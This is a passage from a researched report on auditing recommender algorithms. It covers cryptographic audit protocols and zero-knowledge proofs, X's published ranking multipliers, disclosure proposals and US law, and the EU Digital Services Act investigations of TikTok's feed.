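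Godinot and colleagues propose hiding most of the audit from the company to make small changes harder. The two sides agree on a long list of questions. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that commits the company to its answers without revealing them. The auditor then randomly chooses some of the questions and retrieves only those answers, without the company learning which ones.

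This last step uses a technique called private information retrieval. Suppose there are four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 and sends them to the company, which multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the results:

$$1 \times 0 + 0 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 1$$

The encryption lets the company do this arithmetic without seeing which number is the 1, and only the auditor can decrypt the total. The method is fast. Retrieving an answer took 28 milliseconds from a 128-megabyte collection and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one.

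A company that doesn't know which answers will count has to alter answers throughout the list. Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for three kinds of prediction, assuming a company wanted to hide half of the gap between two groups. The table shows some of their results with 50 check questions.

| Prediction and groups compared | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, hidden audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, hidden |
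|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The full list was twice as long as the audit, so altering about four times as many answers meant altering about twice the share. This made detection considerably more likely in the first two cases but barely more likely in the third. In that case, the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of the list, so a company could hide the gap with very few changes.

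The protocol prevents the company from tailoring its answers to only the questions that count. But the company still sees the whole list and can alter all its answers. It can also behave differently on questions outside the list, so the list needs to represent ordinary use.

Godinot and colleagues tested programs that make yes-or-no predictions, not recommenders. An auditor could test a recommender by submitting viewing histories and recording which video it recommends next. To look for preference shifts, the auditor would need histories that cover months, and would have to get them from outside the company to be sure they were genuine.

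### Scores that a new caption can't improve

A company may also be able to improve its score without falsifying any answers. Suppose a regulator uses software to rate how harmful each video looks, from 0 to 1, and passes a platform if the videos in teenagers' feeds average at most 0.20. The software rates one harmful video 0.85 with its original caption but 0.10 with a milder one. The platform could fill every feed with the version that has the milder caption and pass.

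Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, propose that the auditor publish groups of items that mean the same thing and give every item the highest score in its group. Both versions of the video would then count as 0.85. They prove that this puts a ceiling on the harmful share of recommendations, $H$, whatever the platform chooses to show:

$$H \leq \frac{M}{\alpha} + \eta$$

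Here $M$ is the average score under the new rule, $\alpha$ is the lowest score of any harmful group, and $\eta$ is an allowance for errors in labelling and grouping. If $M$ is 0.20, $\alpha$ is 0.85 and there are no errors, harmful items can make up at most 23.5% of recommendations. If the auditor used the original ratings, the lowest score for a harmful item would be 0.10 and the limit would be 200%, which rules nothing out.

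The allowance for errors has to cover the worst case, not the average, because if the auditor wrongly labels a few harmful videos as safe, the platform could recommend mainly those.

The guarantee applies only to the versions and groups the auditor has published. Burnat and Davidson's analysis doesn't cover new versions or attempts by the platform to influence the groupings. Building the groups is also difficult. If caption A means roughly the same as B, and B roughly the same as C, all three end up in one group, though A and C may differ in ways that matter. The tests used synthetic data, and Burnat and Davidson don't claim the method is ready for real audits.

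This safeguard works better against harmful items than against efficiency-driven manipulation. A recommender could gradually change someone's tastes with videos that are each harmless and still get an excellent score.

### Proving which model ran

A zero-knowledge proof allows a company to show that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use such proofs in an auditing system called ZkAudit, which has four steps:

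1. The company publishes hashes of its training data. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and the company can't feasibly find other data that would give the same code.
2. It trains its model and publishes a hash of the learned weights, along with a proof that they came from training on that data.
3. An auditor chooses a test, such as whether the recommender ranks a post lower than its own predictions imply.
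4. The company runs the test and publishes the result, with a proof that it used the same data and weights.

To produce a proof, the company's software writes the computation as a grid of numbers with rules that connect them. For a formula like Twitter's, one row might contain the multiplier 13.5, a predicted probability of 0.04 and the result 0.54, with the rule that the first two numbers multiply to give the third. Real systems convert decimals to whole numbers first. The software then encodes the grid as polynomials and produces a short proof that every rule holds. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the secret numbers. As long as the cryptography is sound, a company can't feasibly prove a false result.

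Such proofs could help with releases like Twitter's, which left out the learned weights. To test them, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained a small recommender, based on a Facebook design, on 900,188 film ratings from MovieLens. Checking a proof of one training step took about 6 milliseconds, but producing it took 3 to 24 seconds, depending on the precision. The table shows the computing time for whole audits.

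| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Estimate how highly an item ranks, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| Estimate how highly an item ranks, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Train the recommender twice under different conditions and compare the results | $8,456 |

The most expensive audit is the most relevant to efficiency-driven manipulation. A company could use it to compare its recommender with one trained in a setting where changing users brings no benefit, as Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest, and to prove the result. But the company would need a model of how users respond in each setting, and the proof wouldn't show that this model was realistic.

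Large platforms would pay far more. Each of the two training runs cost about half a cent per rating. At that rate, one run on a billion interactions would cost about $4.7 million, and a platform's model would be much larger than the one in the trial. Costs may fall as the methods improve. Researchers are already applying them to bigger systems. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for example, deals with proofs of training for large language models.

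The company also has to show that ordinary users get the model the auditor tested. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests publishing a hash of the learned weights with the test results. When someone uses the model, the company can supply a proof that contains the same hash. Proving every recommendation would take a lot of computation, but a company could publish hashes of all its feeds and let an auditor choose a random sample to verify.

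Hashes could also have shown when Facebook's feed changed in 2020, but only if they covered the ranking rules as well as the learned weights. A company can demote posts after its model has made its predictions, without changing the model. Similarly, a proof about X's scoring model wouldn't cover how X gathers candidate posts or inserts advertisements.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights, and can't detect manipulated training data. A company that removed embarrassing records before publishing its hashes could still produce valid proofs. An inspector with legal access to the original logs, such as the auditors who examine large platforms every year under the DSA, might find the missing records.

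Even with genuine data, proving that a company ran the algorithm it declared doesn't show that the algorithm is harmless. In the calm and outrage example, a company could declare that it ranks items by expected viewing time, prove that it does so, and still show everyone outrage.

*Confidential Guardian* (2025) goes further by using cryptography to prove whether a hidden model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events it rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The software groups predictions by probability, compares them with the true answers, and alerts the auditor if the error exceeds a public limit. But a well-calibrated recommender can still manipulate people, since it can make its predictions accurate by changing how people react. A company could use the same cryptography to prove that its recommender passes a test for manipulation, but researchers would first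 have to agree on the test and find trustworthy data on how users change and whether they object.

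## What would publishing the code or the objective reveal, and what would it cost?

Zero-knowledge proofs suit a company that wants to keep its recommender secret. A company could instead publish all or part of the recommender for outsiders to inspect. It could publish at least six different things, but most of them wouldn't show whether the recommender manipulates people.

The calm and outrage example, in which retraining led a recommender to show everyone outrage, helps to compare them.

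| What the company publishes | What a reader would find | What the reader could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | "We suggest videos we think you'll want to watch" | Nothing about changes in taste |
| Objective | The company wants more viewing time and tests new versions for five sessions | The company would gain if users' tastes changed |
| Multipliers | One point for each minute predicted in the current session | Very little |
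| Code | Engineers train the model on everyone's logs, without separating newcomers from users whose tastes have changed | Retraining could favour outrage |
| Trained model | It predicts 12.8 minutes for outrage and 10 for calm | The recommender will show outrage, but the reason is unclear |
| Experiment results | Users who got outrage watched it for 8 minutes at first and 14 later | Tastes changed and viewing time rose |

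Only the experiment shows that people changed, and it doesn't show whether they objected unless the company also asked them. The other items help a reader decide what to test.

### What readers learned from Twitter's code

In March 2023, Twitter released code and multipliers for its recommender, but no trained model, data or experiments. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, concluded that outsiders couldn't use the release to find out why Twitter had recommended a particular tweet, or why its recommender amplified some kinds of content. Twitter suggested that people train the models on simulated data, which gives engineers useful practice but teaches them little about how information spreads among real users.

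The most informative item was the list of multipliers, which Twitter stored separately from the code. The list had no multiplier for how long a user would pause on a tweet while scrolling. The Institute welcomed this, because ranking by pauses promotes posts that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share.

The code also revealed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four. This didn't necessarily multiply their views by the same amount. If a tweet needs a score of 0.3 to appear near the top of someone's feed, for example, doubling a score of 0.2 brings it into view, but doubling a score of 0.1 does not. Measuring the average effect would take an experiment that only Twitter could run.

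Outsiders could still object to the boost. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the first change anyone proposed to the public code was to reduce the boost. Recommender researcher Jonathan Stray pointed out that American regulators might require Twitter to label the boosted tweets as ads if the boost counted as paid promotion.

Readers could find the boost for subscribers because somebody deliberately wrote it into the code, but efficiency-driven manipulation comes from patterns that a model learns from data. The Institute notes that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. Publishing the algorithm without the data would therefore leave out the more important part.

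### X's Grok-based recommender

The public code soon went out of date. By January 2026, X had not updated it for about two years, according to a Verge report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Opens The Black Box*. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X then published the code for a new system, and that Musk promised to publish it again every four weeks with notes on what had changed.

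The new recommender uses a large neural network, adapted from the language model Grok from Musk's company xAI, to predict how a user will react to each post. The accompanying description, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, shows that the final score is still a weighted combination of these predictions.

The January release was in some ways less informative than the 2023 release. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X removed the multipliers "for security reasons" and left out the trained model and any information about its training data. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, readers could see that a predicted block lowered a post's score and a predicted reply raised it, but not by how much.

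John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that such releases only seem to make auditing possible. He also thought X's own engineers would find the new system harder to understand, because more of the decision now happens inside the network. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, couldn't reproduce the recommender without the trained model.

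A fuller version followed in May. According to its description, quoted in Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, X had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". This claim was about the information that goes into the network, and the company still decided how much each predicted reaction should count. The engineering newsletter Machine Learning At Scale looked through the code and found that the weighted sum was still there, with 22 actions whose values engineers had chosen.

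According to Hello AI, the May version also predicted whether a user would pause on a post and for how long. Comparing the releases therefore revealed that X had added the kind of signal whose absence the Knight First Amendment Institute had welcomed in 2023. Without the multipliers, nobody outside X could tell how much the signal mattered.

X published multipliers again in August, and some penalties were far larger than the 0.5 points for a like. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists −234 for a report, −59 for muting the author, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block. A post with a 1% chance of a report therefore loses 2.34 points.

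*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists what X still withheld, including the learned weights in use on the platform, the instructions X gives Grok for checking posts, the advertising auction and the way X compiles each user's history. In several places, X had replaced the thresholds for severe content with a dummy value of 9.99.

X's head of product, Keith Coleman, emphasised to TechCrunch, in remarks quoted by Slashdot, that people could run parts of the system themselves. But running those parts doesn't show what X itself is running. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk had promised in July to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the live system matched it. That check would require access to X's servers or something like a zero-knowledge proof.

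Frequent releases do let outsiders track changes. An X user who reads every new version with the help of a chatbot, Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, recorded the multiplier for "not interested" from August to early December 2026. It went from −43.2 to −55.72, so X seems to have started taking users' objections more seriously. But the multiplier for a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the ratios between multipliers affect the ranking:

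$$\frac{43.2}{0.5} \approx 86 \qquad\qquad \frac{55.72}{0.708} \approx 79$$

If these figures are right, "not interested" cancelled out 86 likes in August and only 79 in December. A reader needs the whole list to interpret any number in it, and sometimes even that isn't enough. Mick couldn't confirm whether another change in the December release was active, because the public code didn't include the switch that controlled it.

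### Angry replies

A study of X published in August 2026 shows how much the multipliers can help find a problem. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how researchers surveyed 715 users about 19 personal values, such as humility and hedonism. They compared posts in each user's algorithmic feed with posts from accounts the user followed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them.

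The researchers attribute this largely to replies. People often reply to posts that make them angry, and the recommender treats the reply as a sign of interest. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, according to Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X?*, but had a disproportionate influence. The study was observational and used data from September and October 2024, before X introduced its current system.

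Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the finding was "no longer true", in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. He said X had known that angry replies were causing people to see more of this content, and that the reply predictor was the largest contributor. So the month before, X had boosted that predictor fifteenfold for friends' posts, which he said had greatly reduced the problem.

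Anyone who read Twitter's list in 2023 could have suspected the reply multiplier, since one predicted reply counted as much as 27 likes. But researchers needed users' feeds to find out that people were replying in anger, and only X could compare the reply predictor's contribution with everything else in the formula. Outsiders also can't check Bier's claim about the repair. Publishing the experiment behind it, with the amount of hostile content in each group and users' opinions of their feeds, would have been more informative than another release of code.

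The study is about what people see, so it doesn't show that the recommender changed anyone's values. But Bier's response suggests that a company may understand such a problem well before the public does.

### Reporting what the recommender optimises

Publishing the objective would reveal X's targets, which its files don't contain. The blog post *Spilling the Recommended Beans*, which applies Pasquale's remark about guesswork to recommenders, is the first of three arguing that companies should be made to disclose what they optimise.

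The second post, AI Futures' *A Policy for More Transparent Recommender Systems*, says what companies should report to an independent public authority. For example, a company would have to state whether it was trying to maximise time on the platform or keep paying customers. It would also have to list the information it used, down to whether it recorded users hovering over a video's thumbnail.

The third, AI Futures' *A (Relatively) Specific Proposal on How to Regulate Algorithmic Disclosure*, models the rules on financial reporting:

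1. Large listed companies report the variables and the full objective of every ranking step to a government agency.
2. The agency publishes the reports in a standard, accessible format.
3. A company can ask the agency to withhold something for a set period, but has to show that secrecy is in the public interest. Spam filters are an obvious candidate.

Requiring only large companies to publish would spare small ones the paperwork. It would also let a small company keep a new method secret while it still lacked the data to compete.

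AI Futures compares the reports to food labels. American regulators argued in the 1960s and 1970s that leaving out important information could be as deceptive as giving false information. Many people ignore or misunderstand the labels, but people with allergies depend on them, and journalists and researchers use them to compare products. A parent worried about a child's screen time might similarly want to know which apps maximise it.

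The proposal has a weakness that food labels don't, because a company has objectives at several levels. It could truthfully report its scoring formula but omit the targets its teams have to meet and the tests used to decide which version to launch. The report would also need to cover launch criteria, including how long the tests last, since test length determined whether calm or outrage won in the earlier example.

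Even a complete report would describe only the incentive, and many users who disliked the objective would stay because their friends were on the platform. The proposal would help regulators and researchers more than it would help consumers choose between platforms.

The posts also disagree about how much companies would have to disclose. The second says they wouldn't have to reveal trade secrets, but the third calls for a full description of the objective, which many companies consider a trade secret.

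### What the law already requires

In the European Union, Article 27 of the DSA requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, the main parameters of their recommenders. They must give the most significant criteria, explain why some matter more than others, and tell users about any options for changing the parameters.

A company can comply without publishing any numbers. The company in the calm and outrage example could write that its main criterion is how long it expects someone to watch a video, because viewing time indicates interest. That would be accurate, but readers still wouldn't learn that the recommender was changing what people found interesting.

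General descriptions may not satisfy many users either. Ruohonen (2023), in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, analysed answers to a public consultation that the European Commission held in 2020 while preparing the law. In 583 answers, people said they didn't have enough information about why platforms recommended things to them, and in 58 they said they had at least some. Those who had looked for an explanation often found it too vague or too hard to understand, and a vague paragraph in the terms and conditions would draw the same complaint. The numbers don't represent all Europeans, because people with complaints are more likely to answer a consultation.

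Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, which passed in 2024 and took effect in July 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. Platforms must publicly explain how they assess users' views of content quality and how these assessments affect ranking. They must also describe the product experiments they run on large groups of users and report the results.

Of the items in the table at the start of this section, only experiment results could directly expose efficiency-driven manipulation, so the Minnesota law is aimed at better evidence than Article 27 is. Its effect depends on what companies report. The company in the example could announce that users in the outrage group watched for 64 minutes over five sessions, compared with 50 in the calm group, and present this as proof that they liked the content. Readers would need the figures for each session to notice that the outrage group's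 viewing rose from 8 minutes to 14.

### Publishing what companies find out

In *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) divide what companies could disclose into documentation, data, code and research. They think code is of little use by itself. For instance, a high multiplier in the code for some kind of post doesn't mean that users see a lot of it, because that also depends on how many such posts people write.

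Platforms could publish more useful documentation than Article 27 requires. Stray and colleagues mention a public log of all major changes to a recommender, and notices when a platform is using emergency measures. Readers of the 2020 election study would have learned from such notices that Facebook's algorithm wasn't in its normal state.

Publishing data is harder. Facebook once gave researchers a large dataset of web links that people had shared, but it turned out to lack data from about half of Facebook's US users. Researchers who can't compare a dataset with the company's own records may not notice such a gap.

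Research results come closest to what the public needs to know. A 2022 report from the Global Partnership on AI, an international group of experts, compares the methods available to outsiders with those that companies use themselves (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*). It concludes that companies' own experiments provide far better evidence, partly because they can include very large groups of users without recruiting volunteers.

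The groups in these experiments can still influence each other, because people in one group see posts and replies by people in the other, but there are ways to reduce this. Knott and colleagues propose that companies and outsiders design such experiments together to answer questions of public interest. They chose the question of whether recommenders make people more receptive to terrorist and violent extremist content. The company would run the experiment internally, so it wouldn't have to hand over its code or anyone's records.

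Twitter had already published one study of this kind. When it introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept 1% of its users, more than 11 million people, on a chronological feed. Its researchers later compared the tweets these people saw in 2020 with those seen by over 46 million users of the algorithmic feed. The algorithm amplified every category of political content in all the countries they examined.

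That study was about exposure, but Twitter could also have tested for preference shifts by showing both groups the same tweets. The groups had spent four years on different feeds, and users hadn't chosen which one they got.

But voluntary cooperation can end suddenly. In 2022, the governments of the United States and New Zealand announced a pilot project with Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined, which develops software for analysing private data. After Musk's purchase of Twitter was announced, the company dismissed the team that worked on algorithmic transparency.

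### Would publication help people game the ranking?

Companies often defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would let people game the system. The strongest version of this argument is that spammers and professional influencers would study a published list of multipliers to learn what gets attention, while most people wouldn't, so the feed would fill up with posts designed to score well. This could make efficiency-driven manipulation worse. If producers learn that angry replies raise a post's score, they will supply more outrage for the recommender to promote.

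Four days after the August release, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gave advice on how to work with the published system. The published numbers make some tricks look attractive. Suppose adding "Am I wrong?" to a post raises the chance of a reply from 1% to 3%. A reply is worth 5.0 points, so this adds 0.10 to the score. To gain as much from likes, the author would have to improve the post enough to raise the chance of a like by 20 percentage points.

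In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), the law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming less often than companies claim. They ask how closely a proxy follows what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it leads to a wrong decision.

How much harm publishing would do depends on the part of the recommender. Publishing the list of insults that a filter looks for would do harm, because people could evade the filter by changing a letter, and their posts would be just as offensive. If a platform ranks posts by whether users later say they were worth their time, publishing that would do less harm. The main way to improve that score is to write posts that people find worthwhile, which is what the platform wants. Ranking by replies falls in between, because replies are easy to provoke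 but sometimes indicate a good discussion.

Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because authors can see how many people each post reached, and anyone who posts often enough can learn what works. This favours large publishers and organised campaigns over occasional users. After X's January release, which contained no multipliers, one post of supposed tips still got more than 350,000 views. Thickstun told Engadget that nobody could have derived such advice from the published code.

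A platform can also respond to gaming without hiding the multipliers. According to Mick, X now labels posts that seem designed to provoke replies, and its published description says that X ignores predicted replies when ranking those posts. The rule is public, but X keeps private much of what Grok uses to apply the labels, so an author can know that trying to provoke replies may lower a post's score without knowing exactly how to avoid detection. The Knight First Amendment Institute made a similar point in 2023, but warned that such defences need engineers, many of whom Twitter had just let go.

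Knowing a company's broad objective gives an author even less to exploit. A spammer who learns that the company wants people to use the app more days each month still doesn't know what to write.

### Trade secrets, privacy and security

The trade-secret argument is strongest for companies that have spent years experimenting to find which combination of rewards works. Knott and colleagues agree that exactly what a recommender optimises is an important part of a company's intellectual property. Publication permanently destroys a trade secret, and American courts sometimes treat this as the government taking property. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on these grounds. The law, which closely resembled the food-label model, would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette.

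But a competitor can't do much with another company's multipliers. They suit one platform's users and one model's predictions, so a rival whose model gave higher probabilities for replies would need different numbers. AI Futures adds that a smaller company that copied a large one's methods would still lack its data. X evidently decided that the risk of publishing its multipliers was acceptable. A trained model is different, because a competitor could run it. Experiment results may also reveal products in development, which is a good reason to allow a delay in publishing them.

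Privacy is the best reason for withholding logs and trained models. Logs record what individuals read, and a model trained on them can reveal some of what they contain. Until 2015, Facebook let app developers collect data about users' friends without the friends' consent, which is how Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of people. Stray and colleagues take privacy seriously, but think that platforms also use it as an excuse. They note that Meta's executives worried about "giving away too much" after people found unflattering information in its data.

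Averages from large experiments pose little risk. Suppose a company publishes the average daily viewing time of 100,000 people and counts at most 120 minutes for each of them. The most that one person can change the average is

$$\frac{120}{100{,}000} = 0.0012 \text{ minutes}$$

Differential privacy hides each person's contribution to a published figure by adding random noise. The noise is proportional to the most that one person's data can change the figure, divided by a number $\varepsilon$ that is smaller when the protection is stricter. With a strict $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the noise would typically be about 0.012 minutes, or less than a second, which is too small to obscure the difference between 8 minutes and 14. The noise becomes a problem only when a company publishes many figures about small groups.

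Security is a good reason to withhold software that detects spam and rule-breaking, and to check code for vulnerabilities before releasing it, but a poor reason to withhold multipliers. X left the multipliers out for security reasons in January 2026, then published them in August.

### Can American law require disclosure?

In the United States, companies can also argue that a disclosure law violates their right to free speech, which includes a right not to speak. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts according to its own standards as expression. A law that makes a platform explain those choices could pressure it to change them, much as having to justify every rejected article could intimidate a newspaper.

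A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument later that year. California had required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express opinions on controversial subjects.

The case for disclosure rests on a 1985 Supreme Court rule that lets states require businesses to include purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services in advertising, provided the burden isn't excessive. Courts disagree about how far this rule extends beyond advertising. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court left open how it would treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own.

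A law would therefore have a better chance if it required companies to disclose quantities that everyone understands the same way, such as average viewing time by session or the length of a launch test. Requiring a company to say how it treats misinformation invites the objection that succeeded in California. Minnesota's requirement to explain how platforms assess quality falls between these, because "quality" can mean either users' survey answers or the company's own opinion of a post.

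### What could be public at low cost

Companies could publish their objectives, including team targets and the criteria for launching a new version, with little risk to users or security. They would mainly lose some competitiveness, but a standard format with fairly broad categories would keep that loss small. They could also publish the multipliers, the rule that combines them, and a dated log of changes. Publishing the multipliers would help some people game the ranking, but X's example suggests a company can do so while keeping its detectors secret.

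The case for publishing the code is weaker. Code takes a lot of work to release safely, goes out of date quickly, and reveals little more about manipulation once the objective, the scoring rule and the training method are public. Trained models, users' logs and the software that detects rule-breaking should stay confidential.

Average results from long experiments are the most useful thing to publish, and publishing them after a delay would do a company little harm. They should show how viewing changed from session to session, how long the experiment lasted, and whether users said they were satisfied. But a company could publish only its flattering experiments. Medical researchers face the same temptation, which is why they register trials before starting them. A company could likewise register each large experiment in advance, with its dates, number of users and main measure, so that outsiders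 would notice if the results never appeared.

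## What have regulators with powers of confidential inspection achieved?

A regulator with the right powers can demand to see an embarrassing experiment that a company has chosen not to publish. In a confidential inspection, a regulator, auditor or vetted researcher can see internal documents, data or code but may not publish them. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has one of the most elaborate systems for this. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the act's strictest duties, which apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

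### From a risk report to a fine

Under Article 34 of the DSA, the company must first assess, at least once a year, the serious risks its service creates, including risks to users' mental well-being, and how its recommender contributes to them. Article 35 requires it to reduce these risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing the recommender. Under Article 37, the company pays an independent auditor to check each year whether it has done both.

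Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission and national regulators can demand data from a company and make it explain how it designed and tested its recommender. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for a company's internal data to study the risks its platform poses. They must be independent of commercial interests and publish their results. A separate rule in Article 40 entitles researchers to data that is already public on the platform.

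If the Commission suspects a breach, it can request specific documents, interview people, inspect the company's premises and order it to explain its algorithms. It then sends the company its preliminary findings, which are accusations the company can answer. The Commission must take this step before it can decide that the company broke the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The company can also offer commitments, which become legally binding if the Commission accepts them.

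| Step | What it provides | Can it reveal the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34 and 35) | The company's own account of risks and remedies | Only if the company describes it |
| Independent audit (Article 37) | Access to relevant data and premises | Yes, if the auditor asks |
| Regulators' access (Article 40) | Data, and explanations of the recommender's design and testing | Yes |
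| Vetted researchers' access (Article 40) | Data for an approved study | Sometimes, depending on the study |
| Information requests and inspections | Documents, code and interviews | Yes, including team targets and launch tests |

An inspector still has to ask for the right evidence. In the calm and outrage example, the scoring formula would reveal little, while session-by-session results from the launch test would show the change in users' tastes.

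Inspection also depends on companies keeping the relevant documents. In January 2025, the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on any changes to its recommender until the end of the year.

A company could still hide a damaging document. The maximum fine for giving the Commission incomplete or misleading information is 1% of annual turnover, compared with 6% for breaking the main rules. A company with a turnover of €100 billion might therefore risk €1 billion by concealing evidence that could lead to a €6 billion fine. Open refusal is more expensive, because the Commission can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For this company, that would be

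$$0.05 \times \frac{€100\text{ billion}}{365} \approx €13.7\text{ million a day}$$

or €5 billion over a year. The daily penalty doesn't help if the Commission never finds out that the document exists.

### How the law protects trade secrets

A company can't refuse a request from the Commission just because the answer contains trade secrets, but officials and auditors have a legal duty of secrecy. The company can also remove confidential passages from the public versions of its risk and audit reports, as long as it sends the Commission the full versions and its reasons for the removals.

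Researchers have weaker rights. A company can ask the national regulator to change a researcher's request if granting it would expose trade secrets or make the service less secure, but the company has to suggest another way of providing suitable data. For example, a platform might offer viewing totals for groups of users instead of its trained model. Those totals could be enough to study preference shifts, since they would show whether two groups came to behave differently.

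### What TikTok's risk report leaves out

TikTok's 2025 risk report shows how little the public can learn from the first step. The company acknowledges that its recommendations can narrow what people see, and that repeatedly watching similar videos, which it calls "Concentrated Content", can harm people's well-being even if no single video breaks its rules (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

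But TikTok rates this risk only as part of a category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates the category as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Isola points out that TikTok says little about what people see after an initial video, how often similar videos follow, or whether the videos become more extreme.

TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which are supposed to avoid showing a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. The report doesn't say how much repetition they allow. To support its medium rating, TikTok cites its removal of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, though dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules.

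Suppose 40 of every 100 videos in a teenager's feed are about sadness, and TikTok's rules allow all of them. TikTok could remove every forbidden video in Europe without changing this feed. Evidence that dispersion works would have to show that the feed contained fewer videos about sadness, or that long runs of them had become less common.

### The Commission's findings on TikTok

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. On 6 February 2026, it accused TikTok of breaking the DSA through the addictive design of its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok ignored important signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission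 also thought people could too easily dismiss TikTok's tools for limiting screen time.

The Commission's evidence included internal data and documents, TikTok's answers to its questions, published research and interviews with experts. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok rejected the findings as "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

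Night-time use is a better indicator of harm than total viewing time, though some people stay up happily. But these findings deal with several features at once, so they don't show how much of the compulsive use the recommender causes. A second set of findings, on 6 November 2026, dealt with the recommender itself.

The later findings concern "rabbit holes", the European Commission's term in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more videos of that kind the feed recommends, and the Commission thinks this can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules.

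The Commission says TikTok's safeguards don't work well enough. Its officials told journalists that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* explains that this is partly because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' requests to see less of something.

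Suppose, for example, that a feed gives a video 1 point for every 10 seconds of predicted watch time and subtracts 2 points if the user has pressed "not interested" on the video's topic.

| Video | Expected viewing | Points for viewing | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad video, after pressing "not interested" | 40 seconds | 4.0 | −2 | 2.0 |
| Cooking video | 15 seconds | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

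The sad video still ranks higher. If the user watched such videos for only 30 seconds, the video's score would drop to 1.0 and the button would work. The button therefore helps a person who can't look away less than it helps someone who is mildly bored.

The audit by Kaplan and colleagues partly supports the Commission, because the button often stopped protecting their cloned accounts once those accounts started watching a topic again. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly.

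TikTok denies these accusations too. A spokesperson said the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted the platform's architecture, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the Commission had by then accused TikTok of breaking EU rules five times without fining it.

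### Did investigators need the algorithm?

The Commission obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. But an official told journalists that the tests hadn't really needed the exact algorithm, because the Commission "had enough information without it".

This supports the objection that people can identify a harmful effect without knowing the objective. But it doesn't show that outsiders could have built the same case, because the Commission had investigated for two and a half years and had documents that independent researchers couldn't demand.

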